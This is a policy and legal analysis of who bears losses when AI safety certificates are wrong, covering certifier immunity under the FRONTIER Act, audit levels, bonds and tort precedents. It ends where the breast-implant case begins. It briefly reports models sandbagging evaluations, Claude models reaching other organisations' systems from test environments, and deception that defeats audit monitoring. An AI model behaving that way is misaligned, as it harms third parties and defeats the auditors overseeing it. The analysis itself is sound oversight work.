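# Who pays when an AI safety certificate is wrong: liability, bonds and guarantees behind certification

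## What an AI safety certificate promises and who can lose when it is wrong

An AI safety certificate is a statement by an outside party that an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets a stated safety standard. The organisation that issues it is the certifier, even if the law or the contract calls it an auditor, assessor, evaluator or verifier. Some US bills and laws provide for certifiers that a government licenses or approves, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Audit reports and attestations also count as certificates when other people act on them in the same way. The arrangement is old in other trades, where accountants sign off company accounts and rating agencies grade bonds. Lawyers and economists use the word "gatekeeper" for a private party whose approval others need or rely on.

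Some AI safety certificates will be wrong, either because the system did not meet the standard on the day of issue or because it stopped meeting it while the certificate was still in force. If the system then does harm, people disagree about who should bear the loss. Some would shield certifiers from lawsuits so that enough firms take up the work. Others would let injured people sue certifiers, require certifiers to post money in advance, or rely on insurers and pooled funds to cover the loss.

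### What the certifier asserts, who pays and who relies on it

Certifiers usually claim a good deal less than "this system is safe", which is how people naturally read a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, gives sample conclusions for audits of different depth. In the shallowest, the auditors test a system for three weeks through its API (the interface by which other software sends it requests) and report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That statement would still be true if the system turned out to be very good at assisting with cyberattacks, because it reports only what the auditors found. In a deeper audit, they would report that records of computing use confirm that the company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed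 size, which could prove false. A certifier can therefore avoid a lot of exposure by careful drafting, so the definition of a wrong certificate above depends on the system and the standard, not on the certificate's wording.

The developer normally pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to please the company it is judging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and developer. For their more demanding audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

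Most people who use a certificate are relying parties, who act on it without having paid for it. They include businesses choosing a supplier, insurers setting a premium, regulators and investors. For many of them, the certificate replaces testing they could not do themselves. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) gives this as a main purpose of outside assurance. It puts the UK's AI assurance market at 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, with independent third-party firms a fairly small part of it. A third-party victim, by contrast, had no dealings with the developer or the certifier and has probably never seen the certificate.

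### Certificates and audits at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

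- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a clause under which outside auditors assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The clause refers to no outside standard, so "intended" presumably means intended by the developer. The clause also does not provide for a bond, insurance or any other payment to people harmed because an assessment was wrong.

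The accord is voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies may well hire the auditors a month before the standards are in place. They set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

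Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from strict rules on who can be an auditor, but the wording of the clause seems to support the objection.

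A commercial certificate already exists for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is based on AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also has an insurance business. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants report on a service company's controls over matters such as security. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk in AI systems and agents. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agents, and Desai notes that testers repeat them every quarter.

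Accounting firms do at least some of the assessing. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Two weeks later BlackLine, which makes software for corporate finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Finance departments may rely on such a certificate although they took no part in writing the standard or assessing against it. If the certificate proves wrong, the fault could lie in AIUC's standard or in the accredited firm's assessment.

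Neither the accord's auditor clause nor the word "certified" tells a reader how hard anyone looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that explicit:

| Level | Length and access | What the auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the API, some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
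| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, logs, staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
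| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Wholly new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these cost estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (systems within about a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Some of them work for AIUC or for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and so have a stake in a larger market for audits. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. It gives less reason to doubt their account of what audits miss, since that account makes audits look less valuable.

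### Four ways a certificate can be wrong

The certifier may have been careless, for example by skipping a test the standard requires, misreading a log, or approving a safeguard that nobody tested. The level of the audit determines what counts as careless. Auditors at AAL-2 are supposed to verify that the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed, while auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements at face value. The same omission could therefore be negligence in one audit and ordinary practice in another, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which it was.

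Or the developer may have deceived the certifier, for instance by hiding a training run or a version of the system without safeguards, or by handing over only favorable documents. Audits at the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and AAL-1 auditors assume more than that. Since AAL-3 was possible in 2027 at the earliest, certificates issued now very probably depend partly on the developer's honesty.

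An honest error under accepted methods is a case in which the certifier did everything a competent certifier would do and the methods were not good enough. Some dangerous abilities appear only after skilled and patient prompting. There is also sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. Brundage and colleagues expect this to become more likely as systems grow more capable. It looks like deception, but if nobody at the developer knew about it, it seems better to class it as honest error, at least where the standard did not require a check for it. (AAL-2 does include such a check, so an AAL-2 auditor who never made it has been careless.)

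The remaining possibility is that the certificate was right when the certifier issued it and the system changed afterwards. This can happen even if the underlying model stays the same, for example when someone gives the agent a new tool, loosens a filter, or routes some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. With quarterly retests, a system can drift for up to three months before the next test.

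Their remedy is to attach conditions to every finding and have the finding lapse automatically when a condition fails. This would make certificates more accurate, but it would also change who bears the losses. After a lapse, no certificate is in force to be wrong, so a customer who did not notice the lapse may have no claim on the certifier.

A correct certificate can seem wrong in two situations. First, a reader may take a narrow finding for a broad one. For example, auditors may correctly report that a company's flagship product is well controlled, while a riskier internal system is outside the scope of the audit. Second, a system can fully meet its standard and still do harm, because the standard was not strict enough or because everybody had accepted some remaining risk.

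Which of the four errors occurred affects who ought to pay. If the certifier was careless, making it pay puts the loss on the party that could have prevented the mistake. If the developer deceived the certifier, the developer is the obvious one to pay, provided it has the money. If the error was honest, nobody misbehaved, so a rule that makes the certifier pay is closer to insurance than to punishment. The developer usually controls drift, but a certifier that promised to monitor the system and didn't has also been careless.

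### Who can lose

Third-party victims have the least protection, since they have no contract with anyone involved. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. An audit that covered only the products on sale would have missed these incidents. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That suit concerns the developer's liability, not a certifier's, but it illustrates the kind of loss third parties can suffer.

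Customers who bought a system because it was certified can lose money directly, and the people they serve may sue them. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit helps a customer show afterwards that it took reasonable care. If a court accepts that defence, the victim has one fewer defendant. A wrong certificate could therefore both put an unsafe system into use and weaken the claims of the people the system hurt.

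The developer can lose sales and owe damages. Anthropic's share prospectus, as Duball reports, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that dealt honestly with a careless certifier has also paid for a check it did not get. The certifier risks its reputation, its accreditation and, depending on the law, its assets. When private money runs out, taxpayers cover some of the losses through emergency services, medical care, public repairs or rescues of companies that the government does not want to see fail, and victims bear the rest.

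Four instruments can put money behind a certificate, and people often confuse them:

- A warranty is a contractual promise by the developer or certifier to pay, or to put things right, if a stated fact proves untrue. It is worth no more than the assets of whoever gave it, and as a rule only the other party to the contract can claim on it.
- A surety bond is a promise by a financial firm (the surety) to pay a named beneficiary (the obligee) if the bonded party (the principal) fails in a duty. The surety may then recover the money from the principal, so the principal still carries the loss as far as its assets reach.
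- Under liability insurance an insurer takes a premium and pays, up to a limit, the damages that the policyholder comes to owe to other people. The insurer ordinarily keeps the loss, and for that reason policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.
- A compensation fund is a pool of money, from levies on an industry or from the state, that pays victims who meet set conditions. It can pay without proof that anyone was at fault, and the wrongdoer may end up paying no more than its competitors do.

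Each of them needs a trigger, the event or finding that releases the money. For a bond behind a certificate, the trigger might be a court judgment against the certifier, a regulator's finding that the certificate was wrong, or harm above some size. These can come years apart, and a certifier's honest error might lead to harm above that size but never to a court judgment against the certifier.

### An invented example

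In this invented example, an AI agent with a current safety certificate causes $600 million of harm. Its developer can pay $150 million. The certifier charged $2 million, has $10 million in assets and carries $20 million of professional insurance, which covers liability for mistakes in its work. The fee is in the range that Brundage and colleagues guess for an AAL-2 audit, and the harm is 300 times the fee. The example doesn't specify which of the four errors made the certificate wrong, because the competing proposals give different answers about who pays for different errors.

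If only the developer pays, the victims receive $150 million, and the other $450 million of harm, three quarters of the total, goes uncompensated. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than its assets can cover. The excess neither compensates anyone nor deters the developer, which would pay the same $150 million whether its agent did $200 million of harm or $600 million.

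## The case for shielding certifiers from lawsuits

Supporters of shielding certifiers can argue that letting victims sue the certifier would make things worse, even though the victims in the invented example are left $450 million short. The certifier's assets and insurance total $30 million, so even a successful suit would recover at most another 5% of the harm. But every firm thinking of assessing a frontier model would have to accept that one bad outcome could bankrupt it.

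Few firms can do this work, and the fees are small next to the possible harm. If a certifier had to pay for all of a $1 billion disaster and the chance of one was 0.2%, the expected loss would equal a $2 million fee, before staff costs. Its owners would stand to lose less than this, because the firm would go bankrupt long before it paid out $1 billion. But bankruptcy gives the most protection to firms with the fewest assets. A big accounting firm puts a large existing business at risk when it takes on a frontier audit, while a start-up risks very little. Liability could therefore keep out established firms and leave certification to ones that couldn't pay for their mistakes.

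Lawsuits cost a certifier money even when it wins. After a disaster, the victims' lawyers will look for any defendant with insurance, and because testing methods are immature, they will usually find some test that the certifier could have run and didn't. A certifier that expects this has a reason to write reports that assert as little as possible. One shielded from lawsuits can more easily say plainly whether it thinks the system is safe enough.

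Supporters of a shield usually argue that, even without the threat of lawsuits, certifiers would be careful, mainly to keep their licence but also to protect their reputation. A firm that only assesses AI systems loses its whole business if the government revokes its licence or regulators stop trusting it. The government can revoke a licence without a victim or a long argument about causation, so it can act on a wrong certificate before anyone is hurt.

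### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put this view into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In early September, a legislation tracker listed no further action on the bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the AI bills that did clear committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

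Companies would have to hire an IVO if they had more than $5 billion of revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The IVO would assess whether the company's safety framework, governance and monitoring keep "catastrophic risk" at an acceptable level. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

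The bill defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a disaster alone would not prove the certificate wrong.

Each IVO would report at least every six months, and a senior official would sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the IVO determined that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. This deals with drift better than an annual certificate, though the seven days start only once the IVO has noticed the change.

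Under Section 3(c), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs, must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified fail, or have failed, to reach the acceptable level. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models failed because the developer didn't make those corrections, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work. Because revocation doesn't require fault, the bill is harsher on certifiers in this respect than a negligence suit would be. An IVO that did competent work but missed a sandbagging model would lose its licence, and so, as the text stands, would one that the developer had deceived.

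The rule also gives IVOs a strong reason to report every problem they can think of, since they could lose their licence for leaving one out. That is better than reporting nothing, but a report with dozens of warnings may not help a regulator much.

Section 5(q) would make a licensed IVO immune from suit and liability, under federal and state law, for all claims over losses that result from or relate to a catastrophic risk coming about in a model it assessed. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The injured person, or a representative of someone who died, would have to prove both the misconduct and the causation by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". Only a federal court could hear the case. The plaintiff could not demand the IVO's documents, where proof of wilful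 misconduct would normally be, until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations under the section and with the applicable regulations and guidance would not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, nobody could recover property losses from the IVO. Suppose a certifier took a bribe to pass a system it knew was dangerous, and the system then did $2 billion of damage without seriously injuring anyone. The certifier would lose its licence, and its staff might go to prison under other laws, but it would owe the victims nothing. The scarcity argument doesn't seem to justify immunity in this case. Honest firms won't stay out of the market for fear of paying for frauds they don't intend to commit, or if some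 would, a high burden of proof should be enough to reassure them.

The immunity also depends only on whether the IVO held a licence "at the time of the assessment", so an IVO that lost its licence because a certificate was wrong would keep its immunity for that certificate.

### The standard borrowed from vaccine law

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which protects makers and distributors of emergency medical products from lawsuits and which the US government applied to Covid-19 vaccines. A person meets that definition only if they acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The Act expressly makes this test harder to meet than negligence or recklessness.

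So an IVO would not normally have to pay for any of the four ways a certificate can be wrong. The exception plainly doesn't cover honest error, deception by the developer, or carelessness, even gross carelessness. An IVO that promised to watch for drift and never looked would be liable only if it also had a wrongful purpose, and saving money on staff probably isn't one.

The comparison with vaccines has some merit. In both cases the government wants a small number of suppliers to do something useful quickly, and the suppliers fear claims much larger than their earnings. However, the PREP Act has two features that the FRONTIER Act lacks. It provides for a fund to compensate people seriously injured by the protected products, so that they aren't left with nothing when they can't sue. It also takes effect only through an emergency declaration with a stated period.

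The IVO immunity has no end date, although a shortage of certifiers might well be temporary. Congress could fairly easily make the immunity last only as long as the shortage, because section 7 of the bill already requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

### Who would still face lawsuits

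The bill gives no reasons for the shield, but some of its other provisions fit the scarcity argument. One provides for the annual reports on the market. Under another, a company that already qualifies does not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The drafters evidently thought there might be no such firm for a time.

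Two other groups would do similar work with less protection. Under section 4(c), a wider set of developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own published safety frameworks. Those auditors need no IVO licence and get no immunity. IVOs may also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. A subcontractor takes on the IVO's obligations for its part of the work, but the immunity clause mentions only a licensed IVO, so a small testing firm without a licence could end up as the one the victims sue. If liability really does drive assessors away, the bill leaves a good deal of it in place. (Whether it does drive them away is an empirical matter, and other trades offer some evidence.)

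The shield also has an odd threshold. It applies when a catastrophic risk materializes, which for property damage seems to mean a loss above $1 billion. The IVO would therefore probably face ordinary lawsuits if a certified model did $600 million of property damage, but would be immune if the damage were $1.2 billion. Since $600 million is already sixty times the assets of the certifier in the invented example, it is hard to defend the threshold on the ground that only enormous claims can ruin a certifier. The IVO's lawyers would presumably argue that the smaller loss also "relates to" a catastrophic risk, even though that risk did not fully materialize. They might win, but only after the kind of litigation the shield was meant to avoid.

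The bill gives the developer no immunity. Section 9 bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It leaves in place generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law, so victims could still sue the developer. But the developer probably could not recover any of the damages from an IVO whose carelessness had misled it, because the IVO's immunity covers "all claims" for the loss and has no exception for clients.

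The bill doesn't require developers or IVOs to carry insurance or post a bond. Developers pay the civil penalties, which reach $1 million a day for most violations, to the government rather than to victims. A state law requiring developers to use only bonded certifiers would probably conflict with section 9, since it would place a new obligation on developers about outside verification. An IVO could still buy a bond voluntarily, but a bond that paid out only on a court judgment against the IVO would almost never pay for a catastrophe. It would need a different trigger, such as the revocation of the IVO's licence.

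### Shielding the certified developer instead

Other proposals use legal protection to get developers to submit to certification. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this protection the carrot, ordinary lawsuits the stick, and compensation without proof of fault the net. A voluntary scheme needs such an incentive, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't, since it makes verification compulsory for the developers it covers.

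Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out such an exchange. Government would authorize and supervise several private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would certify companies rather than particular models, because models change too often. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law, and the scheme would not cover robots or self-driving cars.

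One commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that a full exemption was too extreme, because no set of rules can anticipate every risk and the threat of paying for bad outcomes makes companies look for the risks the rules missed. Ball offered two ways to soften the exemption. Above some size of harm, it could become a presumption that the developer had met the standard of care, which victims could try to rebut. Or a developer could become liable after the fact for a harm so serious that it lost its certificate. If Congress applied the second idea to IVOs, an IVO would lose its immunity along with its licence, which would answer much of the complaint about the FRONTIER Act.

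Ball also doubted that negligence suits deter catastrophes at all. A catastrophe would bankrupt most developers, and he thought that firms tend to ignore risks that large because planning for them is pointless. This is a serious argument, but it also weakens the case for relying on licences. A firm that ignores a small chance of ruin from a lawsuit may also ignore a small chance of ruin from revocation. The best reply is that revocation is more likely than a ruinous lawsuit because it can happen without a disaster, but this is true only if somebody is actively looking for wrong certificates.

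Another reader asked what would stop a lax certifier from setting up and approving everyone. Ball answered that government could withdraw the certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. Developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But Ball added that withdrawal would be "a really expensive thing for a state to do", so the harm would have to be quite bad before a state did it.

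The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. If only two or three firms can assess frontier models, revoking one licence removes a large part of the country's capacity to assess them. The bill requires revocation once the Under Secretary has made the finding, but an Under Secretary who fears losing that capacity can delay the finding. Having fewer certifiers strengthens the case for shielding them, but it also makes the threat to revoke their licences less credible.

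People also disagree about whether certification can work yet. Ball wrote that no insurer wanted to cover these risks because nobody could model them, and a reader replied that certification agencies "will have the exact same problem". Ball accepted that safety assessments were still too weak in 2025 but expected them to improve within about a year. They have probably improved, but a legal shield for the developer will be easier to justify once audits reach Brundage and colleagues' two higher levels, where the assessor could catch deliberate deception.

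California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further than Ball. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms*, a commentator's newsletter, says the bill would have had private "Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations" certify AI models and applications, and given the owners of certified models a broad shield against claims for personal injury and property damage. The newsletter objects that this shield would remove companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release, which would put a heavy burden on the certifiers.

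A certificate can also help a developer in court even if the law gives no immunity, because it can serve as evidence of reasonable care. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), quotes a draft report to the state's governor saying that outside verification lets companies demonstrate good practice, "potentially reducing their liability exposure". Victims can counter the certificate with their own evidence, for example that the certifier never tested the feature that failed.

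Connecticut dropped a proposed immunity in favour of a milder measure. The original version of SB 5 included a "safe harbor program", but a state Senate amendment removed it and added a pilot of independent verification, according to Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office. Under the amended version, the Department of Consumer Protection could approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The analysis's summary of the pilot mentions no immunity for anyone. Governor Lamont signed the bill, now Public Act 26-15, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *SB 5 in Five*.

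Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the Connecticut pilot as voluntary, with a "trusted market signal" as the reward for companies that pass. Fathom promotes IVOs, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms to people and property, with "legal clarity" among the incentives. That phrase could mean anything from letting a jury consider the certificate to granting complete immunity, which could leave victims with no claim at all.

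### What the victims would lose

One objection to shielding certifiers is that it leaves victims with only the developer to sue. Supporters can reply that the certifier's money would hardly have helped, and that the FRONTIER Act requires IVOs only for companies with billions in revenue, which can usually pay far more than the $150 million in the invented example. This is a good reply on compensation, at least for disasters that the developer survives, but a weaker one on deterrence. A certifier with $30 million at stake might well do another month of testing to protect it, even if $30 million would be a tiny part of the victims' losses.

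Lawmakers could also pair a shield for certifiers with a tougher rule for developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Together, the two measures would put the loss on the developer, which controls the system and earns most of the money from it.

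The opposite combination, in which Congress shields the certifier and a state shields the developer, is the dangerous one, because a victim of a catastrophe would have no one to sue except perhaps a customer who had misused the system. This could happen without any legislature intending it. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act stops states from adding obligations on developers, but a state law that gives certified developers immunity adds no obligation, so it would probably survive. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns more generally that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An audit that narrow does little good, and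 it would do harm if it also brought immunity.

The table applies each design to the invented example and its $600 million of harm. It assumes that the certifier was careless and that victims can collect the certifier's full $30 million under ordinary law unless a shield prevents this. It also assumes that the FRONTIER Act covers the developer, though the developer would be too small for the Act to apply.

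| Design | Developer pays | Certifier pays | Victims go without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | $150 million | $30 million | $420 million |
| FRONTIER Act, over 50 people killed or seriously injured | $150 million | Nothing | $450 million |
| FRONTIER Act, property damage only | $150 million | Probably $30 million | $420 million |
| SB 813 | Nothing | $30 million | $570 million |
| Ball's exchange, a customer misused the agent | Nothing | $30 million | $570 million |
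| Ball's exchange, no misuse | $150 million | $30 million | $420 million |
| Certificate as evidence, court still finds the developer negligent | $150 million | $30 million | $420 million |
| Certificate as evidence, court accepts it as proof of care | Nothing | $30 million | $570 million |
| FRONTIER Act plus a state shield for developers, over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Nothing | Nothing | $600 million |

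Shielding the developer costs these victims five times as much as shielding the certifier. If the certifier's error had been honest rather than careless, a negligence suit against it would fail, and no row would include its $30 million.

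## The case for making certifiers liable in court

A developer buys a certificate mostly because customers, insurers and regulators will believe it. If they suffer losses by relying on a certificate that was wrong because the certifier was careless, supporters of liability think the certifier should compensate them, since taking away its licence would not make up their losses.

Liability also affects certifiers' incentives. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment about breast implants, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, pointed out that a manufacturer can sue its certifier under their contract for being too strict. If nobody else can sue the certifier for being too lax, the threat of lawsuits only pushes it towards approval. The judges wanted certifiers to face both risks.

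US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules for AI, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). They are talking about developers, and even for developers there are few precedents on who owes what. No court seems to have ruled yet on a wrong AI safety certificate, so the best guides are rulings on other professionals who check things.

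### Accountants and financial loss

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and had invented much of the money it listed as owed by customers. Ultramares, a finance company that had never dealt with Touche, lent Stern money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern failed.

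In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accounting firm Touche owed no duty of care to a lender with whom it had no relationship, even though a jury had found the firm negligent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake would make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court left open a claim for fraud, which an auditor may commit by certifying something as true without any real basis for believing it.

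A business that buys an AI agent because it saw a certificate on the developer's website is in much the same position as Ultramares. Oddly, each reader's claim under this rule gets weaker as the certifier publishes its certificate more widely, because the class of possible claimants grows.

Many American courts now follow section 552 of the second Restatement of Torts (1977), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can owe damages for financial loss, but only to the people they meant to guide, or knew their client meant to guide, in the transaction they had in mind or one much like it. The supplier need not know those people's names. A certifier that knows the developer will give its report to three banks bidding for an AI agent could owe a duty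 to those banks, but probably not to a fourth that downloads the report a year later.

California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after rejecting a wider one that would have protected everyone the auditor could foresee relying on the audit. The ruling matters for AI because several of the leading developers are in California. The court reasoned in part that investors can protect themselves by doing their own checks or negotiating better terms. That argument is less convincing for AI, because a hospital or small bank cannot test a frontier model in any depth, and the developer wouldn't give it enough access to do so.

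Under a further clause of Section 552, which legislators could easily overlook, anyone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. If a state made AI certification compulsory to protect customers, it might widen the group of people who can sue the certifier, even if the law never mentioned liability.

The British rule is narrower in practice. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had really made a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, even though Caparo was already a shareholder when it bought most of the shares. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors,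 but Caparo had used it to decide whether to buy.

A claimant can win under *Caparo* only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties had a close enough relationship, and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. An English court would therefore first ask what the AI certificate was for. A certifier that writes "for the use of the board only" on its report makes it much harder for anyone else to argue that the certificate was meant for them.

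### Testers and physical injury

Courts have been more favourable to people who suffer physical harm. Section 324A of the same Restatement covers anyone who undertakes a service for a client that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third party. A provider whose carelessness leads to physical harm can be liable to the third party if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party, or if the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the provider.

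The third ground is important for people who have never seen the certificate, because it is met if the developer relied on the certifier's finding when deciding to release a system.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a plaintiff injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American testing organisation that had examined and approved the design. UL had not made the extinguisher and had no contract with the plaintiff, but a federal court in Delaware applied the principle in section 324A and refused to dismiss the negligence claim before trial. The court ruled that UL could owe the plaintiff a duty of care, but did not decide whether UL had been careless.

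Zayda Hanberry slipped on her kitchen floor, blamed the soles of her shoes, and sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation proceed because the publisher had lent its reputation to the product, for its own profit, to encourage people to buy it. But the court rejected strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, because it thought that someone who endorses a design shouldn't have to pay for a single badly made pair.

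An AI certifier could try to use the same distinction. If the certified configuration was sound and a customer's altered copy did the damage, the certifier would argue that the copy was like one bad pair of shoes. The argument is weaker when the developer sends an update to every customer at once, because the whole product has then changed.

Several reasons support treating injury more generously than financial loss. Physical harm usually has natural limits, because a faulty extinguisher can only hurt the people near it, while a false balance sheet can cost anyone who lends to the company, buys its shares, or deals with somebody who did. Financial loss is also partly a transfer, since the people who sold Caparo its overpriced shares kept the money. Lenders can spread their risks or charge for them, but a person with burns cannot. Judges also value life and health more than money.

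AI weakens the first of these reasons. A model that helps with a cyberattack could stop thousands of companies from trading without injuring anyone or breaking anything, and the certifier might owe them nothing. Yet a faulty system running in many hospitals at once could injure enough people to have worried Cardozo. In the invented example, victims with $600 million of physical injuries would have a much better claim against the certifier than businesses with $600 million of lost sales.

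### The PIP breast implants

The closest precedent for a wrong AI certificate is probably the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP deceived the certifier that approved its procedures, and PIP had no money left to compensate its victims.

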